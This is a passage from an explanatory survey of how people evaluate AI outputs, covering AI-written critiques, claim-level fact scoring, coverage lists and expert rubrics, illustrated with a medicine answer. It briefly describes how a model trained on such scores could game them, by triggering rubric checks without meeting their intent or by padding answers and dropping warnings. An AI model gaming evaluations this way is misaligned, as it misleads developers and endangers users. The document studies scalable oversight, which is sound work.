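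The researchers also tested critiques on natural errors, using programs in which an earlier contractor had found a clear problem. People who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more comprehensive critiques than people who worked without them. These assisted critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they included fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, and critiques by unaided people included the fewest.

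In OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to an unaided person's 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. They preferred critiques by a person working with CriticGPT to an unaided person's 60% of the time.

These results suggest that people helped mainly by removing false alarms. They often kept the critic's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added new ones. A team that works this way will miss most of what its critic misses.

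The measure of comprehensiveness also depends on what the raters notice. Contractors from the same pool were given a description of the known bug and rated whether a critique had missed any clear and severe problem. If neither the critic nor the rater noticed a second bug, the critique could still get full marks.

In a separate experiment, critiques didn't help significantly. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. To find pairs that were hard enough, the researchers had to sample many solutions from the model, but they gave the critic only one attempt at each solution. They suspect this imbalance is why the critiques didn't help more. The experiment also used an early critic without the search procedure, so a stronger critic might have helped.

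### Errors in answers that had been rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated flawless. Most of these answers were not code, unlike most of what the critic had been trained to review. When the critic identified a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that the first had rated flawless.

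The 24% includes only answers in which the critic had identified a problem, while the 6% comes from a check with no such filter, so the difference doesn't show that critiques made people four times as good at finding errors. Suppose the critic flags 250 of 1,000 answers and reviewers confirm a serious problem in 60 of them, or 24%. A second annotator who reads all 1,000 without help would also mark down 60, at the 6% rate. In that case, the critic's main contribution would be to reduce the reading from 1,000 answers to 250. The two sets of 60 could also contain different answers, and some reviewers may have lowered a rating because a weak critique persuaded them.

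The test still found hundreds of errors in answers that had been judged perfect. A developer could use a critic this way to decide which outputs get an expensive evaluation, but answers whose flaws the critic misses would then be less likely to get one.

### When a review is already there

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found much less benefit. In the experiment, 29 developers with industry experience completed 72 reviews of 12 small Java and Python programs, in which the researchers had planted 48 issues. Most of the issues, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain. The rest affected what the program did. For instance, one program converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

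Developers reviewed the code under three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In the first, they had no review to start from. In the second, they started from a review that GPT-4 had written in response to a one-sentence request. In the third, they started from a complete review that listed exactly the planted issues. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told developers they were automatically generated.

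| | No review supplied | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Of these, kept from the supplied review | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Share of planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |

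(The differences in time were not statistically significant.)

Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues in each GPT-4 review. (Dividing the average number kept, 7.1, by the average number suggested, 8.8, gives 81%.) As a result, they reported many more issues, but the additional ones were mostly minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers rated the planted issues 2.2 on average, the other issues that unaided reviewers found 1.8, and the other issues that GPT-4 suggested 1.6.

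The supplied review seems to have limited what developers looked for. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had also found the half they usually find, independently of what GPT-4 had listed, the final reviews would have contained about 1 − 0.58 × 0.5 = 71% of the planted issues, but the median was 50%. Part of the shortfall could be because people and GPT-4 notice the same easy issues. But developers with a GPT-4 review reported only 4.7 issues of their own, compared with 7.7 when they started without one.

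The number of distinct lines supports the same conclusion. A typical review with GPT-4's help didn't cover clearly fewer lines than an unaided review, but the unaided developers commented on different places from each other, while those given a review tended to comment on the lines it mentioned. Paying several people to review the same output is much less useful if they all start from the same critique.

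Critiques may also make overall ratings more alike. In a small pilot, four people who saw the same AI critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), which reports the pilot, raises the possibility that the critique anchored the ratings, but one paper and four people can't establish an effect.

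Tufano and colleagues warn that their experiment may have been too small. In their statistical model, a GPT-4 review left the odds of finding a planted issue almost unchanged, but it could plausibly have done anything from roughly halving those odds to roughly doubling them. Someone who finds 50% of the issues unaided would then find between 33% and 67% with the review. The experiment therefore can't rule out a gain nearly as large as the 18 points in the summary experiment.

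### More comments, but not always more flaws

Critiques increased the number of comments by about 50% in Saunders's experiment on summaries and 53% in Tufano's on code. The results differ only for planted flaws, so a developer who only counted comments would have judged the critiques equally successful in both experiments.

One likely reason for the difference is how good the critic was compared with the evaluators. Unaided labelers found only 27% of the flaws in the misleading summaries, so the critic could add many more. The developers found half of the planted issues without help, and GPT-4's reviews contained slightly fewer. CriticGPT was far better than the contractors at finding planted bugs, so the contractors could improve their critiques just by accepting its comments.

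The share of flaws in the final evaluation can be written as

*ca* + (1 − *c*)*s*,

where *c* is the share of flaws that the critic reports, *a* is the share of those that the evaluator accepts, and *s* is the share of the remaining flaws that the evaluator finds alone. In Tufano's experiment, *c* was 0.42. If developers accepted 89% of these issues, the supplied reviews account for 37 of the 50 percentage points. The other 13 points come from the 58% of issues that weren't on the list, so *s* was about 0.22. Without a supplied review, developers found about half of all the issues.

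This estimate mixes means with medians, and the issues that GPT-4 missed were probably harder than average. Still, it shows how a critic could be useless or even harmful when most of its comments are correct. An evaluator may search less because the critic's list looks complete, and then miss as many flaws as the list adds, or more.

The critics also differed in training. Saunders and McAleese trained theirs to write critiques, while Tufano gave a general chatbot a simple request. But ordinary ChatGPT also beat the contractors in the CriticGPT experiments, so training can't be the whole explanation. The type of flaw may matter more. A reviewer can nearly always suggest adding a comment to a program or structuring it more neatly, so a general review can fill up with minor suggestions and leave out a serious bug.

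AI critiques can catch problems that people miss even when they aren't hurried. The labelers who checked summaries typically spent about six minutes on each, but the contractors who wrote critiques of code spent about 50 minutes on each program and still missed bugs that CriticGPT caught.

Some experiments can't separate better detection from a change in strictness. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* is an example of this problem.

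In this 2024 experiment, people marked the errors in translations and then scored each translation. When an automatic system had marked suspected errors in advance, the translations ended up with three times as many marked errors, and people gave them lower scores. The extra marks may reflect real errors, but the researchers note that the system's marks may also have primed people to focus on the negative.

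Seeing existing comments can help reviewers as well as narrow their attention. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and others, in which 85 people reviewed code and some of them could see existing review comments. The comments helped reviewers find specific types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. Like an instruction to think about security, a comment can draw attention to a whole class of flaws as well as to a single line. To keep this benefit without narrowing the review, Tufano and colleagues suggest supplying the automatic review only after people have finished their own.

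### Newer critics

The models in these three experiments are several generations out of date. Few published experiments have given human evaluators critiques from newer models and counted how many known flaws the evaluators found with and without them.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports one of the closest experiments, which used Qwen models and exam questions. People answered questions, assessed AI answers, or assessed AI critiques of those answers. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, the smaller model's answers were right 46.1% of the time. People who assessed the answers were right 53.1% of the time, and people who assessed the critiques were right 56.3% of the time. The critiques seem to have helped a little. But the experiment measured whether people reached the correct answer to an exam question, so the result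 doesn't show whether they would notice a missing warning in a long answer.

Other recent experiments are similar but vary or measure something else. At the Swedish company WirelessCar, developers tried an AI code review that appeared at the start and one that they could request. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that they generally preferred the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Preference is a poor guide to detection, as the students who liked the model solution showed. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers planted faults in Python code and tracked reviewers' eye movements, but they varied only whether the code was labelled as written by AI.

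Cost is one reason for the shortage. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of solutions in which experts have marked the errors, notes that accurate labels for errors in long reasoning are expensive and slow to produce. The problem gets harder as critics improve, because researchers need flaws that they know about but the critic doesn't always find.

Newer critics seem to write better critiques. Trębacz and colleagues found that a GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run the code. CriticGPT saw only the request and the answer. But false complaints remain a problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that newer AI reviewers of scientific papers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer but were less often correct.

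Tufano's complete reviews give some idea of what might happen with a much better critic. Developers kept nearly all of the planted issues on the list and still reported an average of 5.6 other issues. They saved no time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. But every planted issue on the list was real, so the experiment can't show how often developers would have accepted a convincing false one. The over-reliance in the DeepMind fact-checking experiment suggests they might often have accepted one.

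## Annotation studies that split answers into separate claims

Evaluators who start from a critique tend to focus on the issues it raises. Claim decomposition requires a verdict on every statement, which is meant to keep evaluators from skipping any. Much of the interest in this method comes from long-form question answering, in which a system answers an open question with a paragraph or more. Researchers there found that people who judged whole answers overlooked factual errors and disagreed about what mattered.

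### Judging a long answer as a whole

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, asked volunteers to choose between two answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The volunteers preferred a human-written answer to one version of the researchers' system by 68% to 14%, so they could see large differences in quality. Most were computer science graduate students, and in interviews afterwards they said they often couldn't tell whether a technical answer about history, politics or biology was correct, even with Wikipedia. They also said the answers were long, with each pair taking about two minutes to read carefully, and that the hardest to judge were right in one part and repetitive or contradictory in the rest.

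Expertise helps with the first difficulty. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 people with degrees in seven fields to compare 140 pairs of answers and explain each choice in a paragraph. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes per question. The researchers compared 50 of these explanations with 50 by the non-expert labelers who had judged WebGPT's answers. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and labelers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for experts and 6 times for labelers, who more often chose an answer for being short or specific. The two groups judged different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

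Experts still disagreed about which answer was better. Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to experts weighing the same qualities differently, which more careful judging wouldn't change.

In one example, an expert compared two answers about the causes of baldness. One gave hormonal and environmental causes, and the other gave a single theory. The expert preferred the first but pointed out that both omitted a third major cause, genetics. That omission appears only in the expert's explanation, so a reward model trained on the choice alone would learn that the first answer was better but not that it left out genetics.

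Asking directly about factual errors doesn't solve the problem either. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave crowdworkers a list of error types and told them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. Hidden instructions had made some of the answers cautious and others assertive. The researchers also checked a subset carefully themselves:

| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
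| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

(The figures exclude answers in which the model refused the request.)

The crowdworkers caught at most about half of the faulty answers when the tone was cautious and about one in eleven when it was assertive, assuming every error they marked was real. These ratios are rough because the researchers checked at most about 60 answers per tone. Answers that seemed more assertive also tended to get higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68.

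Overall impressions seem to influence judgments of individual errors. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a question with an answer to a different question. Crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though the facts were no worse. Checking for specific errors also influences overall scores. People who did this first gave scores that followed those errors more closely than people who gave only a score.

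Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) gathered a much larger dataset, *LFQA-HP-1M*, of 1.3 million preferences between long answers from three existing collections. For about 5,000 pairs, they scored both answers automatically on nine qualities and fitted a simple model to predict which one people had preferred. The model predicted 68% of preferences correctly. Coherence had a weight of 0.59, completeness 0.41 and factuality only 0.05, which might seem to show that people care far more about completeness than about facts.

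I would not read much into these weights. About 70% of the pairs came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the "preferred" answer is one that got more votes despite being posted later. A language model scored completeness, and such models are poor at detecting what is missing, so the score may measure how complete an answer looks. The factuality scores were also automatic, and noise in them would shrink the weight on factuality.

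### From an answer to a score

Claim decomposition replaces the overall impression with many small verdicts. It usually has five steps:

1. Split the answer into statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. Rewrite each statement so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "it" with a name.
3. Drop statements that nobody could check, such as opinions.
4. Check each remaining claim against a source.
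5. Combine the verdicts into a score.

Suppose the chatbot gives a short version of the medicine answer: "You can take this painkiller with your blood-pressure tablets. It reduces inflammation and has no effect on blood pressure. Take 400 mg up to three times a day, with food. You'll be glad you did."

The last sentence is an opinion, so it drops out at step 3. The other three sentences contain six claims:

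| Claim | Verdict from the handbook |
| --- | --- |
| An adult can take the painkiller with blood-pressure tablets. | Supported |
| The painkiller reduces inflammation. | Supported |
| The painkiller has no effect on blood pressure. | Not supported |
| The usual dose of the painkiller is 400 mg. | Supported |
| An adult can take that dose up to three times a day. | Supported |
| People should take the painkiller with food. | Supported |

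The usual score is precision:

precision = supported claims / all checked claims = 5/6 = 83%.

This formula comes from *FActScore* (Min and colleagues, 2023), which uses claims smaller than a sentence because one sentence can be partly true and partly false. For example, an evaluator who had to give the second sentence of the medicine answer a single verdict could defend "true", "false" or "partly true".

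Min's method checks every statement, which makes little sense for answers that include advice or opinions. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) added the third step in *VERISCORE*, checking only claims that someone could plausibly prove true or false. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which builds on their method, quotes their definition of such a claim as a single event or state, with all the details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify it.

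Software now does most of these steps, but people can do any of them. The DeepMind fact-checking assistant also began by splitting sentences into claims, although that experiment didn't test the splitting separately.

### Why precision cannot register an omission

The missing kidney warning doesn't affect precision, just as it doesn't affect a score built from ratings of single sentences. *FActScore* acknowledges that a model can get a higher score by writing fewer facts or declining to answer.

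The formula shows when training would discourage the chatbot from adding a warning. Suppose *S* of an answer's *N* claims are supported, and the chatbot considers adding one that is right with probability *p*. The expected precision after adding it is

(*S* + *p*) / (*N* + 1),

which is higher than *S*/*N* only if *p* is higher than *S*/*N*. An answer with 19 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 95%. A chatbot that is 90% sure of the kidney warning would lower its expected score by including it, even though a patient would surely want to hear it.

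Song and colleagues' score tries to correct for this by also rewarding length. As *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes it, developers first choose an expected number of supported claims, *K*, usually the median across all the models' answers to questions of that kind. An answer's recall is the number of its supported claims divided by *K*, up to a maximum of 1. The final score, F₁, combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

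F₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If *K* is 10, the medicine answer has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.5, so its score is 0.63. Adding the kidney warning raises the score to 0.71. Adding one true sentence about the year the painkiller went on sale also raises it to 0.71, and adding five such sentences raises it to 0.95. The score rewards more true claims whether or not the patient needed them. If every model leaves out the kidney warning, the median won't show that either.

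### Listing the content first

To detect omissions, evaluators need a list of required content written before anyone judges the answer. Researchers who evaluate summaries and search systems were writing such lists long before chatbots, and they call each item a nugget or a content unit.

Nenkova and Passonneau's Pyramid method (2004) starts from several human-written summaries of the same text. Annotators list the pieces of information in the summaries and weight each one by the number of summaries that contain it. The list therefore depends less on what one writer overlooks than a single reference answer does, but the method requires several writers for every text.

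The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, used a less labor-intensive version for questions that ask for a description of a person or thing. One assessor listed the nuggets and marked each as vital or acceptable. Systems lost credit for missing a vital nugget but not for missing an acceptable one. A later method for evaluating summaries uses atomic content units, which are minimal facts taken from a single reference summary. Annotators extract these facts and then check which ones a new summary contains.

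All three methods produce some form of coverage score. In its simplest version,

coverage = listed nuggets present in the answer / all listed nuggets.

For the medicine question, a pharmacist might list five nuggets: most people can combine the two medicines, the painkiller can raise blood pressure, people with weak kidneys should ask a doctor first, the usual dose, and the advice to take it with food. The short answer contains the first and the last two. Suppose the chatbot then revises it in different ways:

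| Version of the answer | Precision | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5/6 = 83% | 3/5 = 60% |
| False claim deleted | 5/5 = 100% | 3/5 = 60% |
| False claim deleted, five true facts about the painkiller's history added | 10/10 = 100% | 3/5 = 60% |
| False claim deleted, kidney warning added | 6/6 = 100% | 4/5 = 80% |

The second version is accurate but incomplete, and only the coverage score reveals the omissions. Coverage does not detect false claims, since it is 60% with or without the false claim. A developer who wants to catch both omissions and false claims needs both scores.

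Coverage also depends on how complete the list is. If the pharmacist had thought of long-term use, there would be six nuggets and the second version would score 50%.

Some recent annotation studies only partly use this idea. In *LFQA-E* (2024), annotators who had studied the relevant subject extracted the key information from a reference answer and looked for similar statements in two responses. They used the results to choose the more informative and complete response or declare a tie, so an item missing from both responses had no effect on the verdict, as in the baldness example.

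*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a quicker method for evaluating long reports written by AI research tools. Experts used a single five-point scale to rate whether the report covered all the aspects they had expected. This method uses experts' knowledge of what belongs in a report but doesn't require them to write down what they expected. As a result, nobody can later check whether a low rating reflects a serious gap or a strict expert. Experts who form their expectations while reading may also expect mostly what the report mentions.

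### Agreement on smaller units

Most of the evidence on how splitting affects human judgments concerns agreement. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom et al., 2023) surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% did not use human evaluation for them. Of the 44 that did, 37 had people judge each summary as a whole.

The researchers then compared the two approaches on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Some annotators gave each summary one overall rating for faithfulness, meaning that the summary states nothing the source doesn't support. Others judged every clause as faithful or not, and the share of faithful clauses became the score. Three people judged each item. The table shows how far apart their scores were on a 100-point scale, measured by the average standard deviation:

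| Summaries | One overall rating | Clause by clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order on average, but clause-level scores gave more precise estimates for the same number of summaries.

Annotators can give closer scores without finding the same errors. If two annotators each mark three of a summary's 20 clauses as wrong, both score it 85%, even if they marked entirely different clauses. The largest improvement in the table is for the stories, but the researchers took the overall ratings for those from an earlier study with different annotators, which may explain part of the improvement.

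Another experiment in the same paper gave more reassuring results for individual clauses. The researchers altered 50 clauses in human-written story summaries by swapping names or adding negations, then adjusted the surrounding text so that nothing looked inconsistent. Annotators judged these clauses and 50 unaltered ones with 93% accuracy, and they agreed well with one another on individual clauses (a kappa of 0.71).

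That is far better than the crowdworkers did in the experiment on assertiveness. But these annotators had relevant professional experience and a source text that settled every question. The experiment shows that people can do well when they check clause by clause, but because nobody judged the altered summaries as a whole, it can't show how many of the errors they would have caught without the splitting.

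The 93% was for annotators who worked without highlights. Others saw highlights on the story sentences that seemed to match each clause, and they were no more accurate, even when the researchers had picked the sentences by hand. With hand-picked highlights, people took 60 seconds per clause on the first five clauses, versus 116 without highlights. Over the whole summary, the median times were almost identical, at about 40 seconds per clause. Once annotators knew the story, they could usually find the passage themselves. Several said they had to read the whole source anyway, because a highlighted sentence might leave out who it was about.

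Everything in *LongEval* concerns faithfulness, so none of these scores would register an omission.

### Error marking in translation

Translation researchers have compared overall ratings with error marking, another way to make evaluators look closely. The evaluator highlights each error in the text and labels its type and severity, and these marks determine the score. The evaluator doesn't have to judge every claim, but can't lower the score without marking an error.

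In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested this on news translations from an annual competition. For each of two language pairs, they took ten sets of translations, including some by people. Three professional translators judged each segment, usually a sentence, and each marked up to five errors in it. A major error counted 5 points, a minor error 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1.

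Other groups gave the same translations overall ratings from 0 to 6. The results from English to German show how the rankings changed:

| Translation | Competition's own ratings | Crowdworkers, overall rating | Professionals, overall rating | Professionals, error marking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human, first version | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Human, second version | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
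| Human, deliberately free paraphrase | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Best machine translation by error marking | 3rd | 3rd | 4th | 4th |

The rater's expertise, rather than error marking, seems to explain most of the correction, since professionals who gave only an overall rating produced the same top four. The paraphrase is the clearest example. Crowdworkers probably marked it down because its wording departed from the original, but professionals could see that it was correct.

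Freitag and colleagues argue that error marking still separates close competitors better. They compare two Chinese-to-English systems that differed by 0.04 points in the professionals' overall ratings and by more in their error scores (0.19 in the text, but 0.29 going by the table's scores of 5.19 and 5.48). But the two scales aren't directly comparable. As a share of the range between the best and worst of the ten, the gap is about 9% on overall ratings and about 12% on error scores. The gap between the lower-ranked human translation and the best machine is 58% of the range on both. For ranking systems, then, error marking added little to the professionals' overall ratings.

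Error marking added more for individual segments. The two methods agreed only moderately on these, with a rank correlation of about 0.5, and only error marking recorded what the raters thought was wrong. In an expensive evaluation of one output, that record may be more useful than the score, because a second person can check each mark and a developer can see whether a low score reflects one dangerous mistake or several awkward phrases.

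With error marking, raters can also record omissions, which they can't do with claim checking. The list of error types included omissions, and raters could compare the translation with the original text. In Chinese-to-English translation, omissions made up 8.6% of all marked errors, and raters considered 61% of them major. The human translations lost more points for omissions than the machine translations did. The medicine answer has no original text to compare it with, so a list of nuggets would have to take its place.

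Raters still differed in how much they reported. From Chinese to English, the strictest professional's average error score was 6.27 and the most lenient one's was 3.50, although each judged a similar amount of work from every system. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement between pairs of raters of 0.584 from English to German and 0.412 from Chinese to English. It describes this agreement as significantly better than that of other ways of evaluating translations, but one professional still marks plenty of errors that another doesn't.

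### What splitting can hide or distort

A claim score depends on how the annotator divides the answer into claims. In the medicine example, if an annotator treated the dose, the frequency and the advice about food as one claim, the answer would have four claims, three of them supported. Its precision would fall from 83% to 75%, even though the text would be the same.

Splitting can also change what a claim means. Suppose an answer states that adults with healthy kidneys can take three tablets a day. If the splitter writes "Adults can take three tablets a day", the evaluator may mark a careful sentence as false. To prevent this, the definition of a checkable claim requires the necessary details, but somebody has to recognise which details those are. The extraction method matters too. Song and colleagues report that human evaluators found their method's claims more sensible than those of earlier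 methods across eight kinds of task.

The step that removes uncheckable statements creates another gap in coverage, because it can remove advice. A splitter might well drop "There's no need to bother your doctor about this," which could be the most harmful sentence in the answer for a patient with weak kidneys.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the original precision score: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim is equally important, and the facts in the source neither conflict nor overlap. The medicine answer violates the first two. Its opening claim, that an adult can take the two medicines together, is true for most adults but false for some, so two careful evaluators could reach different verdicts. The false claim about blood pressure counts the same as a wrong date. If the chatbot adds 14 harmless true facts, precision rises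 from 5/6 to 19/20, but the danger to the patient stays the same. Severity levels like those in error marking reduce this problem if evaluators can agree on which errors are severe.

Evaluators who check each claim separately can miss flaws in the answer as a whole. An answer might state that the painkiller is available without a prescription, that millions of people take it every year, and that serious side effects are rare at the usual dose. All of this can be true and still mislead a reader with weak kidneys. Evaluators can also miss contradictions. One paragraph might allow three tablets a day and a later one two tablets every six hours, which is eight a day. If the two instructions refer to tablets of different strengths, an evaluator could find a source for each and never notice that a patient can't follow both. The volunteers who judged long answers in 2021 found contradictory answers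 especially difficult, and splitting answers into claims doesn't make contradictions easier to judge.

Faulty reasoning is also hard to catch one claim at a time. Suppose the chatbot writes: "The painkiller raises blood pressure slightly. Your tablets lower it. You therefore don't need to check your blood pressure more often." The first two sentences are true, but the third doesn't follow from them. If the splitter drops the third sentence as advice, only the two true claims remain and the answer scores 100%.

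These examples are invented, and none of the studies above measured how often such faults occur in practice. An evaluator can catch many of them by checking the claims, then rereading the whole answer and asking what the patient would do next. This rereading has the same weaknesses as any overall judgment, but by then the evaluator has already checked the facts.

### Time and sampling

*LongEval* annotators took a median of 41 seconds per clause. At that rate, a 20-clause summary would take one annotator about 14 minutes, or three annotators about 41 minutes combined, not counting the time to read a source of several thousand words. Answers to open questions take longer because each claim may need a different source. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people with Wikipedia passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, so 20 claims would take 50 minutes.

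Writing a list of nuggets takes expert time too, but a developer who compares many systems or versions on the same questions can reuse the list for every answer.

Annotators can save time by judging only some of the claims. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues simulated this by drawing random subsets from their complete annotations. With half of the clauses, the summaries ranked in much the same order as with all of them (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between annotators grew by 30% to 40%. For the biomedical summaries, judging 30% of the clauses or fewer gave a wider spread than a single overall rating.

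Sampling is much riskier when the aim is to find every serious flaw. If an answer contains one dangerous false claim, an evaluator who checks a random half of the claims has a 50% chance of not checking that one. If three evaluators each check a separately drawn random half, the chance that all of them skip it falls to 12.5%, but together they do as much work as one and a half complete checks. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues warn that partial checking may be unreliable for summaries with very few errors. They didn't consider this a problem for the systems of the time, which made many errors. As systems improve and errors become rarer, sampling becomes less suitable for finding them.

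## Studies of rubrics written by experts

A nugget list can show what an answer leaves out, but a simple one counts a missing kidney warning the same as missing advice about food, and it doesn't account for false statements. A rubric written for one question can fix both problems by giving each item its own number of points, with negative points for things the answer should avoid.

### From an expert's notes to a score

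OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, pairs each health conversation with a rubric that physicians wrote for judging the chatbot's next reply. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) describes each rubric item as a criterion with a whole number of points, positive for things such as correct advice and clear communication, and negative for things such as unsafe instructions or an overlooked warning sign.

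Writing a rubric like this is slow work. The following procedure combines the practice of several projects and uses the medicine question as an example:

1. A pharmacist reads the question and lists what a good answer must contain, such as the kidney warning.
2. The pharmacist adds what the answer must not contain, such as a claim that the painkiller has no effect on blood pressure.
3. The pharmacist gives each item points according to how much it matters to the patient.
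4. A second pharmacist looks for omissions, duplicates and unclear wording.
5. Both apply the rubric to some real answers. They revise it wherever they disagree about an item or a bad answer gets a high score.

Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, write out the usual scoring formula:

score = points of all items the answer meets, including negative ones / total of the positive points.

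An answer "meets" a negative item by making the mistake it describes. Suppose the pharmacists settle on five items:

| Item | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Tells people with weak kidneys to ask a doctor first | +8 |
| States that the painkiller can raise blood pressure | +5 |
| Gives the usual dose and how often to take it | +4 |
| Advises taking the painkiller with food | +3 |
| States that the painkiller has no effect on blood pressure | −6 |

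The positive points add up to 20. The short medicine answer gives the dose and the advice about food but also makes the false claim, so it gets 4 + 3 − 6 = 1 point. Revised versions score as follows:

| Version of the answer | Points | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1 | 5% |
| False claim deleted | 7 | 35% |
| False claim deleted, five true facts about the painkiller's history added | 7 | 35% |
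| False claim kept, kidney warning added | 9 | 45% |
| False claim deleted, kidney warning added | 15 | 75% |

Like coverage, this score rises when an answer includes the kidney warning but not when it adds padding. It also depends heavily on the weights. An answer with both the false claim and the kidney warning scores higher than one with neither, but another pharmacist might reasonably have chosen weights that reverse the order.

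When points are summed, an answer can also score well despite a serious fault. An answer that meets all four positive items but makes the false claim too contradicts itself, yet still scores 14/20, or 70%. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein point out that a flat list of weighted items can't express prerequisites, alternatives or overrides. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, for example, the rubric should switch to checks that reward other antibiotics and penalise recommending amoxicillin without qualification.

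To fix this, they have a language model turn the rubric into a program that can contain such rules. The program always gives the same answer the same score, but it can detect only what its author anticipated. A program that checks for the word "kidney" would give credit for "Your kidneys will be fine." Dhole and colleagues warn that a model trained on such scores could learn to trigger the checks without doing what they were meant to reward.

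### General and question-specific criteria

A developer with thousands of questions will want to reuse one list for all of them. Dhole and Agichtein used HealthBench to test how much this loses. LLM judges from the Qwen family scored two answers to each question. A physician had written the good answer. For the bad one, a language model had followed rubrics that belonged to other, randomly chosen questions. The judges worked with four levels of detail:

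- no rubric, only an overall score
- five general items: accuracy, communication quality, completeness, awareness of context and following instructions
- 37 more specific items, each shared by many questions
- the physicians' rubric for that particular question.

Judges preferred the good answer most reliably when they used question-specific rubrics. The 37 shared items also worked better than no rubric, but they were coarser, so judges often marked them as met by both answers and many pairs tied.

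A judge who is asked "Is the answer complete?" first has to work out what a complete answer would contain.

The bad answers in this experiment probably made question-specific items look somewhat better than they would in practice, because a model that follows the rubric for a different question will miss many of the items. An answer that is right except for one missing warning is harder to catch, and even a detailed rubric catches it only if an item mentions that warning.

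Ties also affect how to read a related result in *ExecRubrics*. With general criteria, an LLM judge gave the physician's answer the higher score in only 52% of HealthBench pairs. A tie counted as a failure, so the judge may have preferred the bad answer in far fewer than 48% of pairs, and the 52% doesn't necessarily mean it was guessing.

General criteria do have an advantage, since scoring every answer on the same items can show a developer that a system is weak at, say, stating limitations across all subjects. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep this advantage while adding expert knowledge about each task. It tests AI systems that research a topic and write a long report, using 50 tasks in 13 fields.

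Its designers started from 80 existing standards for writing and judging reports. A panel of experts condensed these into 46 criteria, which were then turned into 101 items that apply to every report. Some items measure whether a required component is present and fully addressed wherever it belongs, and others measure how well the system carried it out.

For each task, an expert wrote guidance that lists the content an adequate report should have, as statements a judge can check directly. A second expert in the same field checked the guidance for omissions, redundancies and ambiguities. Each task came from a difficult exam question with a known answer and an explanation, which the first expert could use to write the guidance.

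In the medicine example, the guidance would mention weak kidneys. A general item might be whether the answer states who should not follow the advice. Neither makes the other redundant. If the pharmacist who wrote the guidance forgot about long-term use, a general item about how long the advice applies could still cover it.

### Where the items come from

Someone who writes a rubric from memory may overlook relevant considerations. *RESEARCHQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead draws on survey articles, in which researchers summarise what is known about a topic. A language model turned sections of these articles into 21,400 questions from 75 fields, with about 160,000 rubric items. About 61% of the items in the final rubrics are based on the articles, and the model wrote the rest from the question alone.

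The researchers asked 31 annotators, nearly all Ph.D. students, to judge rubrics in their own fields. The annotators thought 87% of the items deserved at least a sentence in the answer. In 69% to 74% of cases, depending on the type of rubric, they expected that leaving the item out would make the answer worse. Rubrics written from the question alone had the highest share of faulty items, at 11%, including some that required papers that don't exist.

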